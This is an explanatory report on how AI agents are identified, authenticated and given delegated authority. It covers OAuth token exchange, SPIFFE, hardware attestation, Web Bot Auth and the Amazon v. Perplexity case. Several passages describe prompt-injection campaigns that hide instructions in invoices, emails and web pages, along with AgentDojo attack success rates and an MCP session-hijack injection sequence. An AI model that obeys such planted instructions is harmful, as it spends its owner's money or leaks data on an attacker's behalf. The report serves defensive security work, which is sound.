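# Agent identity, authenticated instructions and session hijacking in autonomous AI systems

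## The three checks: which agent, whose instruction, what permission

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The runtime is the software around the model that receives messages, builds the text the model reads, and carries out the model's tool calls. Through those calls an agent can send mail, spend money or change files, usually in the name of its owner, the person or organisation entitled to instruct it. Agent identity is the part of computer security that covers how banks, mail providers and other services recognise an agent. A closely related question is how the agent recognises its owner.

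Engineers built most of the tools for these checks, including passwords, access tokens and digital signatures, for people and ordinary programs, and standards bodies are still working out how far they carry over to AI agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked companies how to identify agents, authenticate them, decide what they may do and keep records of their actions. The paper addressed prompt injection, the placing of text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction, under a separate heading. Separating these questions is sensible because a system can get one right and still fail on another.

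### One firm and its agent

A joinery firm with six staff might use an agent that reads the owner's mail, takes instructions over a messaging app and can pay invoices through the firm's bank. A timber supplier emails an invoice for $1,840, and the owner messages the agent in the app to pay it. The runtime passes the message to the model, the model finds the invoice and produces a payment call, and the runtime sends the call to the bank.

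A payment by the joinery firm's agent requires three checks. In the agent check, the bank establishes that the request comes from the firm's agent and not from some other program that has obtained the account details. In the instruction check, the runtime establishes that the owner wrote the payment instruction that appeared in a chat under the owner's name. The permission check determines whether the person who gave the instruction may order this payment. The owner may. The bookkeeper, who can also message the agent, may order only payments of up to $2,000 to suppliers already on the firm's list.

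*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list. It argues that outside parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action in question. A bank can check all three, but these checks don't establish who sent Tuesday's message. The bank may know for certain that the agent works for the firm and still not know who typed the order, so the runtime has to check the instruction. The permission check is split between the bank and the firm. The bank can enforce a ceiling of, say, $10,000 per payment, but only the firm's side can apply the bookkeeper's $2,000 limit, unless the request includes her name.

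Authentication means checking who a party is. The *Glossary* of NIST's digital identity guidelines describes it as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a device containing a key, that belongs to a particular account. The guidelines apply this check only to natural persons, so applying the definition to an agent stretches it.

Authorization means deciding whether that party may do a particular thing. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent can have a tool without having permission to use it. Permission at one point in a task also does not carry over to the next. For example, the firm's agent may be allowed to read the owner's mail but not to forward it to the timber supplier.

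Message integrity means that a message arrives as its sender wrote it. Without it, even if the owner is who she appears to be and has the right to pay the supplier, someone on the network could have changed the account number.

### The cryptographic tools

The simplest tool is a secret value, such as a password, that only the agent and the bank know. But anyone who sees a password in transit can send it too. A challenge-response protocol avoids this by never sending the secret. The bank sends a fresh value, the agent combines it with the secret and returns the result, and the bank repeats the calculation and checks that the results match.

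The combining step can use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. For a hash function to be approved, NIST requires that it be infeasible to find either an input that gives a chosen output or two different inputs that give the same output. If one digit of the account number changes, the hash of the payment order changes. On its own, a hash detects only accidental changes, because an attacker who alters the order can compute a new hash and send both.

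A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key *k* that the agent and the bank share. To send an order *m*, the agent computes a tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t*. The bank recomputes the tag from the order it received. If the two tags differ, either somebody changed the order or the sender never had the key. But both sides hold *k*, so either could have made the tag, and in a dispute the bank cannot prove to anyone else that the agent did.

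A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The bank, or anyone else, can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) and get a yes or a no. Nobody can feasibly make signatures with the public key, so publishing it is safe, and the agent's side will have difficulty denying later that its key signed the order. NIST notes that a signature does not hide the content or stop a replay attack, in which someone records a valid signed message and sends it again later, when the signature will still verify.

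A nonce and an expiry time in the order protect against replay. A nonce is a value that never repeats under the same key. The bank records the nonces it has seen and refuses any later order that reuses one. A plain counter is enough for this purpose, because the nonce need not be hard to guess. The bank rejects an order after its expiry time, even if it is otherwise valid, and can then delete that order's nonce from its records. Both values must be inside the signed text, or an attacker could change them.

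Many services issue a bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever holds it, instead of requiring a signature on every request. The usual reference is *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of the OAuth standard, which lets an owner give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The sample token in the document expires after 3,600 seconds. An issuer can sign a token's contents, which prevents a holder from extending its life, or it can issue a reference to a record on its own server, in which case the reference must be infeasible to guess. Neither measure protects against theft, because a stolen token is still genuine and the service that receives it cannot tell from the token alone that it was stolen.

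### Four adversaries

The joinery firm has four kinds of attacker to worry about, and they fail or succeed at different checks.

| Adversary | Agent check | Instruction check | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who steals the agent's session at the bank | Defeated | Never takes place | Passes, within the agent's limits |
| Impostor who writes to the agent | Correct | Defeated | Passes, as if for the owner |
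| Author of content the agent reads | Correct | Bypassed | Passes, on the agent's own authority |
| Insider with valid access | Correct | Correct | Defeated, if the rules are loose or absent |

A session is a run of exchanges that a service attributes to one party after a single check at the start. The thief skips that check. He uses a copy of the agent's bearer token to send a request directly to the bank, which finds the token valid and pays. The request never passes through the firm's runtime, so the firm's rules about the bookkeeper are never applied. If the thief takes over the owner's messaging account instead, the bank is dealing with the real agent, but the instruction check fails because the message comes from the owner's account even though someone else wrote it.

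An impostor can open a new account with the owner's name and photograph, without breaking into the real one, and write that he has changed phones and needs a bill settled today. Criminals already use both methods against people. *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* (Dynamic Business, 2026) cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre on business email compromise, in which criminals break into a real email account or imitate one, often a supplier's or an executive's, to redirect payments. Small businesses are frequent targets because they tend to approve payments based on trust and email, without independent verification. An agent that pays because it recognises a display name has the same weakness. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case of phishing that worked on an agent, involving OpenClaw, software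 for running a personal agent.

A content author can attack an agent without posing as its owner or dealing with it as a party. He puts instructions into something the agent will read in the course of its work, such as an invoice. On 26 October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security published a report on a campaign of this kind. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails with fake invoices for about $88,000, invented reply chains and a 10% discount about to expire. They typically went to financial controllers, and the senders posed as co-founders or chief executives of the target company. The emails also contained a hidden message for software, which the attackers encoded in Unicode tag characters and set in white one-pixel type inside an element of zero height and width. The attackers thus acted as two of the four adversaries in the same email, as impostors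 to the human reader and as content authors to the agent.

Security companies have found other attacks of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Three months earlier, in July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covered websites, found by Zscaler, with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such reports establish what attackers send, but not how often agents comply.

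The firm cannot solve this by having the agent ignore what suppliers write, because the agent needs the amount and account number from the invoice. Zhou and Zhang instead distinguish between roles. A document may supply facts that influence a decision, but entering the agent's context does not give it the authority to approve anything. The timber supplier may state what the firm owes, but the owner, or the bookkeeper within her limit, decides whether to pay. When the model fails to separate these roles, the bank receives a request from the right agent, within the agent's limits. The agent has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority has tricked into using its own authority.

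The remaining threat is an insider. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay $6,000 to her brother's company. Her identity and message are both authentic, but a runtime with a rule for each person will refuse the order. One that only checks whether the sender is on the contact list will pass it on, and the bank, which checks only the agent's $10,000 limit, will pay. If she instead submits a false $1,900 invoice from a supplier on the list, all three checks will give the correct answer and the firm will still lose the money. Catching this fraud takes a second person's approval or a later audit, as it did before the firm had an agent.

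### Two attacks under one name

In session hijacking, an attacker takes over a connection so that their messages pass as those of the party that opened the session. Prompt injection takes over the agent's behaviour while the connection stays genuine. Published sources often blur this distinction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" for a type of prompt injection in which the attacker hides instructions in data such as an email, a file or a website. NHIMG's *Agent Hijacking*, a glossary entry on the identities of software and machines, uses the same term for an attacker taking over an agent's execution path, tool access or session state. "Injection attack" is also ambiguous, since NIST uses it to mean feeding forged biometric data or media into a program.

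When an incident report uses the word "hijacking", a reader can work out the type of attack by asking what would have ended it. If cancelling the token would lock the attacker out, it was a session hijack. Cancelling the token does little against hidden instructions in an invoice, because the agent will log in again with a new token and may read the same invoice. Mail filtering doesn't stop an attacker who already has the token.

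CAISI attributes prompt injection to the way developers build agents on language models, in which the runtime generally has to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. Its staff tested such attacks with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing a malicious one. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, and the percentages don't measure how current models would perform, but the increase is a good reason to distrust any low figure that comes only from attacks the developer already knew about. The attack also needed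 no stolen session, since the right agent was working for the right user in each scenario.

The two attacks can also combine. The 2025 security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, divides session hijacking into two variants. In impersonation, the attacker obtains a session's identifier and makes calls to the server as if he were the client, the program on the agent's side. In what the guidance calls session hijack prompt injection, he uses the identifier to send something back to the agent:

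1. The client connects to one server and receives a session identifier.
2. The attacker, who has obtained or guessed the identifier, sends a malicious event under it to a second server.
3. The second server puts the event into a queue that both servers share.
4. The first server collects the event and delivers it to the client, which acts on it.

A flaw in oatpp-mcp, a library for building MCP servers, shows how easy it can be to hijack a session. *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), an advisory from the security company JFrog, explains that the library used a memory pointer as the session identifier, a value that is neither unique nor hard to guess. The advisory lists "session hijacking and prompt hijacking" as consequences. In a longer explanation, JFrog uses "prompt hijacking" for an attack on the session that changes what the AI does without touching the model. Newer versions of the Model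 Context Protocol have no protocol-level sessions, but servers can still issue their own identifiers, and the guidance forbids treating possession of one as authentication. An unguessable identifier would have closed this route into the agent, but it would not have made the model better at distinguishing instructions from other content.

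## How an AI agent is identified

The joinery firm and its bank must agree on what "the agent" refers to before the bank can establish that a payment request comes from the firm's agent. The term could refer to the language model, the software around the model, one running copy of that software, or the firm itself. The bank can have a genuine identifier for any one of these without knowing the others.

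### What an identifier can pick out

| Level | Example | What the bank still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name under which the provider sells the model | The instructions and tools that the firm has added |
| Set of weights | A hash of the file of numbers that training produced | Who is running the file, and for what purpose |
| Deployment | The firm's payment agent, with its model, standing instructions and tools | Which running copy sent the request |
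| Running instance | One process on one server | Which model the process is calling, and what it has just read |
| Operator | The firm, or a company that hosts the agent for it | Which of the operator's agents is acting |
| Task | The payment of one timber invoice | Whether the right agent is carrying it out |

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its weights, because a provider can put new weights behind an old name. The joinery firm reaches its model over the internet, so it never sees the weights and cannot compute the hash itself. Many providers publish model cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one on the card. They find that most identity-related weaknesses are in the deployment, where an attacker can inject instructions,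 steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the model.

Suppose the firm runs two agents, one that pays invoices and one that answers enquiries from the public, and gives both the same key to its bank account. The bank can identify the operator but not which agent is acting, so it will see nothing unusual if the enquiries agent, which reads mail from strangers, starts making payments. A separate identifier for each agent's process would expose this problem, but it would not reveal that someone had rewritten the payment agent's standing instructions.

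### Why methods built for people fit badly

Unlike a person who logs in to a bank, an AI agent does not have a single body, is not the same individual the next morning, and cannot pick up a phone when the bank asks for a code.

Anyone who copies an agent's files also copies any key stored in them. Two programs can then pass the same check, and a service such as a bank cannot tell the original from the copy. Special hardware can hold a key without releasing it, which stops an attacker from copying it, but a malicious program on the same machine may still be able to use it.

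An agent may restart when nobody is there to type a password, so developers often leave an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a service, in a file the agent can read. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against fixed API keys. Anyone who steals such a key can use it, as with a bearer token. The keys also do not convey an identity, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace. If two agents share a key, cancelling it cuts off both.

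An owner can give an agent new instructions in a minute, and text that the agent reads can change its behaviour mid-task. Even when nothing else changes, a model can produce different outputs from the same input. After an agent logs in successfully, a bank therefore still knows very little about what the agent will do later that day.

### How a running process gets a certificate

Companies that run thousands of short-lived programs had to deal with copying and restarting well before language models arrived. Their engineers call a running instance of software a workload, and give it an identity when it starts. The best-established system for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Its identifiers have two parts, a trust domain, such as joinery.example, and a path within it, such as payments-agent. SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, issues a certificate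 as follows:

1. An administrator registers a rule on the SPIRE server. The rule might give the name payments-agent to any process that runs under a certain user account and from a certain software image.
2. The machine that will run the agent proves its own identity to the server, for example with a document signed by the cloud company that owns the machine.
3. The agent's process starts and asks a SPIRE helper program on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password or key.
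4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up its user account and software image, and compares them with the rule.
5. If they match, the helper creates a new key pair and the server signs a certificate for the public key.
6. Before the certificate expires, the helper obtains another one, and the process carries on without interruption.

This solves the problem of the night-time restart because the process does not need a secret to obtain its first secret. The properties that the operating system reports replace the password.

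The certificate contains the SPIFFE identifier, the public key, a start and end time, and the issuer's signature. By default, SPIRE makes it valid for one hour. The certificate normally includes nothing about the model, the agent's instructions or the person the agent is working for.

When the agent connects to a service, each presents a certificate to the other, which is called mutual TLS. The service checks that the agent's certificate has not expired and carries the signature of an issuer it trusts for joinery.example. The agent then proves to the service that it holds the matching private key by signing data from that connection. Finally, the service reads the name in the certificate and looks up what payments-agent may do, a permission check that SPIFFE does not cover.

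The firm's own SPIRE server certifies the name. This is enough for a service inside the firm, but an outside bank would have to decide to trust the firm's issuer, and a business with six staff is unlikely to run an issuer at all. A hosting company could run it instead. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes such an arrangement for platforms that host many agents per customer. The platform keeps a separate issuer for each customer and gives every agent an opaque identifier that it never reassigns. A service is configured once to trust a customer's issuer and can then accept signed access requests from that customer's agents.

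SPIFFE can fail when a registration rule is too broad. If the rule covers every process under a shared user account, malware under that account can also be identified as payments-agent. Proxies can cause a different problem. Many companies route traffic through a proxy that ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the service at the far end receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. In such cases, Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing individual requests with the key from the agent's credential. The signature survives the proxy but isn't tied to a particular connection, so the service needs short expiry times and checks for reuse.

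Otsuka and colleagues observe that a SPIFFE certificate authenticates the container but does not guarantee what the process inside will do next. Kasselman and colleagues specify that a language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The runtime holds the private key and makes the connection, so hidden instructions in an invoice cannot induce the model to print the key, although they can still make the agent a confused deputy.

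### Hardware attestation

The helper program in SPIRE relies on the operating system, so an attacker who controls it can make the helper report anything. Hardware attestation uses evidence from a chip instead. As the machine loads its software, the chip or its firmware computes a hash of each component. A verifier sends a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a key that can be traced to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

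A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip of a certain type recorded certain software at start-up. The manufacturer vouches for the chip, and whoever compiled the list vouches for the software. Of the methods in this section, attestation comes closest to linking a running instance with a set of weights, provided the weights load inside the protected part of the machine. The joinery firm's runtime instead calls a model in a provider's data centre, so attesting the firm's server would not identify the model unless the provider also attested its own machines.

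The hashes also cover only what somebody chose to measure. They could include the agent's standing instructions, but not email that arrives after the measurement. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to defeat attestation. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected a device to a server's memory and extracted its attestation keys. An attacker with such keys can produce a valid-looking attestation for a machine that has no protection. Kasselman and colleagues treat hardware evidence as optional, one of several signals an issuer may consult before granting a certificate.

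### The IETF draft and the NIST project

The paper by Kasselman and colleagues is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload. It requires every agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The draft defines no new protocol and uses OAuth to give the agent permission to act for a user.

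Otsuka and colleagues take the opposite starting point and argue that identity infrastructure for agents cannot be derived from systems designed for humans and has to come from first principles. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because SPIFFE was never a system for humans and copes well with copies and restarts. But Otsuka and colleagues also define identity more broadly, as a continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what others observe it doing, and no certificate can supply that match. Whether this is a gap in identity systems or a separate monitoring problem depends largely on how identity is defined, and the narrower definition has the advantage that a service can check it.

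The draft went to WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. The minutes of its 3 June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support and some doubts. Yaron Sheffer, who favoured taking on the work, said the text felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relation between the workload and OAuth parts unclear. Justin Richer, one of the group's chairs, asked what it means in practice for an agent to look like a workload. The chairs did not yet call for adoption, partly because the group had older documents to finish. The agenda for the IETF's July meeting still listed the draft among proposals from outside the group.

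The WIMSE working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by 9 September 2026. The IETF's status page for the draft lists its successor as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, named after the "agent identity management system" that the draft describes. The adopted text is the group's starting point, not a standard, and the group can still change any of it.

The WIMSE charter, reproduced in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, also limits what the draft can settle. It covers running instances and excludes personal identities and the static identities of software, so the group will not define an identifier for a set of weights or for the joinery firm's owner.

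NIST is working on the same problem for the companies that have to install these systems. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie an identity to hardware, software or an organisation's boundaries. They listed SPIFFE as one way to identify agents and OAuth as the way to authorise them. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems that NIST's cybersecurity centre builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

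Comments closed on 2 April 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, was due to present the lessons from them at a conference on 10 November, and the abstract still described the demonstration project as planned. The initial project will also leave out external agents from untrusted sources, because companies have more control over the agents they run themselves. The first version of the guide will therefore not help the joinery firm if the timber supplier's agent contacts it.

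### Agents on the open web

When a stranger's agent sends a request to a website, the website and the stranger have no credential issuer in common. For decades websites have relied on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself. Any program can send any string, so site owners often check whether the request comes from a network address that the company that runs the named program is known to use. Cloud hosting has made this check less useful because unrelated customers can share addresses.

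Web Bot Auth, which engineers at the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare helped draft, replaces the label with a signature. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a standard location on its domain. The agent signs parts of each request and adds a header that points to that domain. The website then fetches the key and verifies the signature. OpenAI adopted the method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

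A valid signature proves that the request comes from someone who holds the private key that matches a public key published by the domain's owner. Only the owner vouches for that key. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so the site can reliably identify the domain but still has to decide whether to trust its owner. The site also learns little about the levels below the operator. If every ChatGPT agent signs for the same domain, a shop cannot tell from the signature which customer sent an agent or whether two requests came from the same instance.

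The early drafts required an agent's signature to cover the site's name and an expiry time, but not the page address or the body of the request. If an agent signs only the minimum, someone who captures its signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The IETF's related scheme for workloads prevents this by requiring the agent to sign the request's method, its address and a hash of its content.

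Agents that deal directly with other agents need to know more than a name. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, gives each agent a card, a file that lists its name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. The publisher can sign the card to prove that nobody has altered it since, but only the publisher vouches for its contents. A signed card can therefore be wrong, either because the publisher lied about the agent's skills or because it changed the agent without updating the card. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other systems.

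A verifiable credential is a statement signed by a third party, called the issuer. Credentials are often combined with decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A DID is a string that anyone can use to look up a public key, and its holder can create one without asking a central registry. A DID alone proves only that the same key is in use as last time, so the credential adds an issuer's statement about who holds the DID. A trade register might sign a statement that a certain DID belongs to the joinery firm, and the firm might sign another that a second DID belongs to its payment agent. The agent presents both statements to the timber supplier and signs a fresh value with its own key. The supplier checks each signature, the expiry dates and whether an issuer has withdrawn its statement.

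This chain connects an agent to a registered business even though the supplier and the agent have never met. It is only as reliable as the issuers. A register that doesn't check who is applying will certify an impostor, and the supplier cannot detect this from the format. A thief who copies the agent's key can present the credentials until somebody reports the theft. Some kinds of DID have the public key built in, so the owner cannot replace the key without abandoning the identifier. The joinery firm also cannot use such a credential until the trade register offers one.

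### IDs for AI systems

All of these methods help a counterparty decide whether to deal with an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues also considered incidents, after which an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and malfunctions, when someone who encounters the system may not know whom to ask to shut it down. They proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to those who deal with it.

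They compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's registration number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. An agent's ID could similarly lead to the safety certificates of the underlying system, past incidents involving it and a contact at the company that deployed it. If the timber supplier received forty identical orders in ten minutes, it could use the ID to find someone to stop them.

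Chan and colleagues expected much of the pressure to adopt IDs to come from the parties that deal with agents, since a bank or shop can refuse to serve any agent without one. They thought IDs were most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people. Their proposal is more a framework than a protocol, and it needs something like the signatures described above to prevent one agent from using another's ID.

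The obvious objection to agent IDs is privacy. People use agents to ask about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. If every service requires an ID, and an agent's ID is the same across services, companies can combine their records into a history of what a person's agent has done. Governments could ask for the same records.

An agent's ID belongs to an instance of a system and need not name the user, so a deployer can issue a new one for every session. A shop would then see a new number each time, and only the deployer could connect it to a customer. The deployer might do so only after an incident or a court order. Similarly, other motorists can read a car's number plate but cannot normally look up its owner. Limiting IDs to consequential actions would also keep them out of most private reading and conversation.

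This reply is convincing about the shops, at least when the agent doesn't give them a name and delivery address anyway. It is less convincing about the deployer, which would hold a record linking each user to each session. Some credential schemes let a person prove a fact, such as being a customer in good standing, without revealing which customer they are. These schemes would reduce what the shop learns, but they still need someone who can trace an agent after an incident, and that party can misuse this ability.

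### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of the methods above require the agent's operator to take part, and an operator may have good commercial reasons to refuse. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is an example. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string showing that the user had activated an AI agent. Amazon could have used such a string to block the assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered its user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

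Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity had to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

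The deciding question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user gives the assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for the next step. Amazon argued that Perplexity had accessed its computers because Perplexity's servers steered the assistant. The court disagreed because those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which the court took to mean a person, so it treated the assistant as a tool the user had used to access Amazon. The judges were also wary of a reading that could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

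The court attributed the access to the human user, not to the software or the company whose servers directed it. It limited this finding to the meaning of "access" in the two statutes and to the facts before it. Different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to count as gaining entry itself. The court also left open other forms of liability for what an agent does, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

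Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then returned to the district court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

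The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon again complained that the agent does not identify itself while browsing. It added that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, although Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use they had accepted. If Muse did not announce itself, Amazon must have recognised it in some other way, and such methods can mistake a person for an agent or miss an agent that imitates a person well.

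## How an owner's authority is passed to an agent

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to let it log in as its owner, and Amazon's complaint that Muse appears to store customers' credentials is about this method. If the joinery firm's owner gives the payment agent her bank password, the agent can do everything she can, including applying for a loan or changing the contact details on the account. The bank cannot hold the agent to a lower payment limit than hers because it cannot tell the two apart. If $6,000 goes missing, the bank's log will list the transfer under her name, and she will have trouble showing that she didn't make it.

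### Impersonation and delegation

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) call this arrangement impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the IETF's standard for trading one token for another. An agent that impersonates its owner has her rights within some defined context, and no service in that context can tell it from her. Impersonation does not require a password. A server can issue a token that expires after an hour and only allows reading statements, but if the token identifies only the owner, these limits don't show services that an agent is using it.

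Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can recognize that the agent is using some of the owner's rights on her behalf. A bank, for example, can then set a limit that applies to the agent but not to her, and record both of them in its log.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. It treats agents that click through websites as a separate and harder problem. Such an agent, like Perplexity's Comet assistant, works in a browser where the user is already logged in, so the site receives much the same requests as it would from the user and doesn't apply its permission checks for programs. Delegation also requires the service's support, so if the joinery firm's bank offers only a website for people, the firm cannot set up delegation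 on its own.

### The consent flow

OAuth involves four parties. The owner has the account. The client is the program that wants access, in this case the agent's runtime. The authorization server checks the owner's identity and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the account and accepts those tokens. A bank may run both servers. A typical flow has six steps:

1. The runtime sends the owner's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading balances.
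2. The owner logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never receives her password.
3. The bank shows her the requested scopes, and she approves or refuses them.
4. If she approves, the bank sends her browser back to the runtime with a short-lived code.
5. The runtime sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token. It often also receives a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens later.
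6. The runtime attaches the access token to each request, and the bank checks it before acting.

The code in step 4 passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. OAuth 2.1, the revision that the Model Context Protocol uses, therefore requires a technique called Proof Key for Code Exchange. The runtime generates a random value, sends its hash in step 1 and reveals the value itself in step 5. A program that intercepts only the code cannot supply the value.

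South and colleagues use the example of buying a flight to explain why this effort is worthwhile. A user could put her card number in the agent's prompt and ask it to stay within a budget, but the budget would hold only if the model followed the instruction and nobody tricked it. They prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit the agent cannot change.

The access token normally identifies the owner and the client's registration with the authorization server. That registration may cover many agents, for example when a hosting company registers once for all its customers, so, like a shared key, it doesn't identify which agent is acting. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, warns against inferring the acting agent from the client registration for this reason.

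### A token that identifies two parties

Token exchange can put the agent's identity into the token. The runtime sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the owner, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also specifies the scopes it needs and the service where it intends to use the new token. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this owner. The subject token can include a `may_act` field, which identifies an agent that is eligible to do so. The server should also authenticate the program that makes the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen subject token could exchange it for new tokens.

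Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce a token for impersonation. Even when the runtime supplies both tokens, Jones and colleagues let the server's policy determine whether the new token identifies both parties. A bank that wants delegation has to configure its server to issue tokens that do.

For the timber invoice, the decoded token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
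  "sub": "owner@joinery.example",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent@joinery.example" },
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "account:read invoices:pay",
  "exp": 1796121000
}
```

| Field | Meaning | How the bank uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the bank's authorization server | Selects the public key for checking the token's signature |
| `sub` | The subject, on whose behalf the request comes | Finds the account and the owner's own rights |
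| `act` | The actor, which is using those rights | Applies any limits specific to the agent |
| `aud` | The audience, the service that should accept the token | Refuses the token at any other service |
| `scope` | The permissions, separated by spaces | Refuses actions outside the list |
| `exp` | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Refuses the token after 10:30 UTC on Tuesday 1 December 2026 |

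The token doesn't contain the amount or the supplier's name. The scope `invoices:pay` covers any invoice, so the $10,000 ceiling has to come from the bank's own rules for this agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds OAuth scopes too coarse for agents in general. For example, a scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents the task requires or when the task is over. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests partly addresses this by letting a client request permission for a specific transaction, with details such as the payee and amount.

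The bank could also use the subject field to apply the bookkeeper's $2,000 limit. If the bookkeeper has completed her own consent flow, the runtime can request a token with her as the subject, and a bank that knows her limit can refuse anything larger. But the runtime chooses whose token to use, so if an impostor writes to the agent under the owner's name, the runtime will request a valid token with the owner as the subject.

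An exchange happens once and does not tie the new token to the old one. If the owner's original token expires at 10:00, a token the runtime obtained from it at 9:55 may work until 10:30. Cancelling the original does not automatically cancel the new token either, which is a good reason to give exchanged tokens short lifetimes.

### Adding a sub-agent

Suppose the payment agent passes the timber invoice to an invoice agent that deals with one bill at a time. The invoice agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the server nests the earlier actor inside the current one:

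```
"sub": "owner@joinery.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "invoice-agent@joinery.example",
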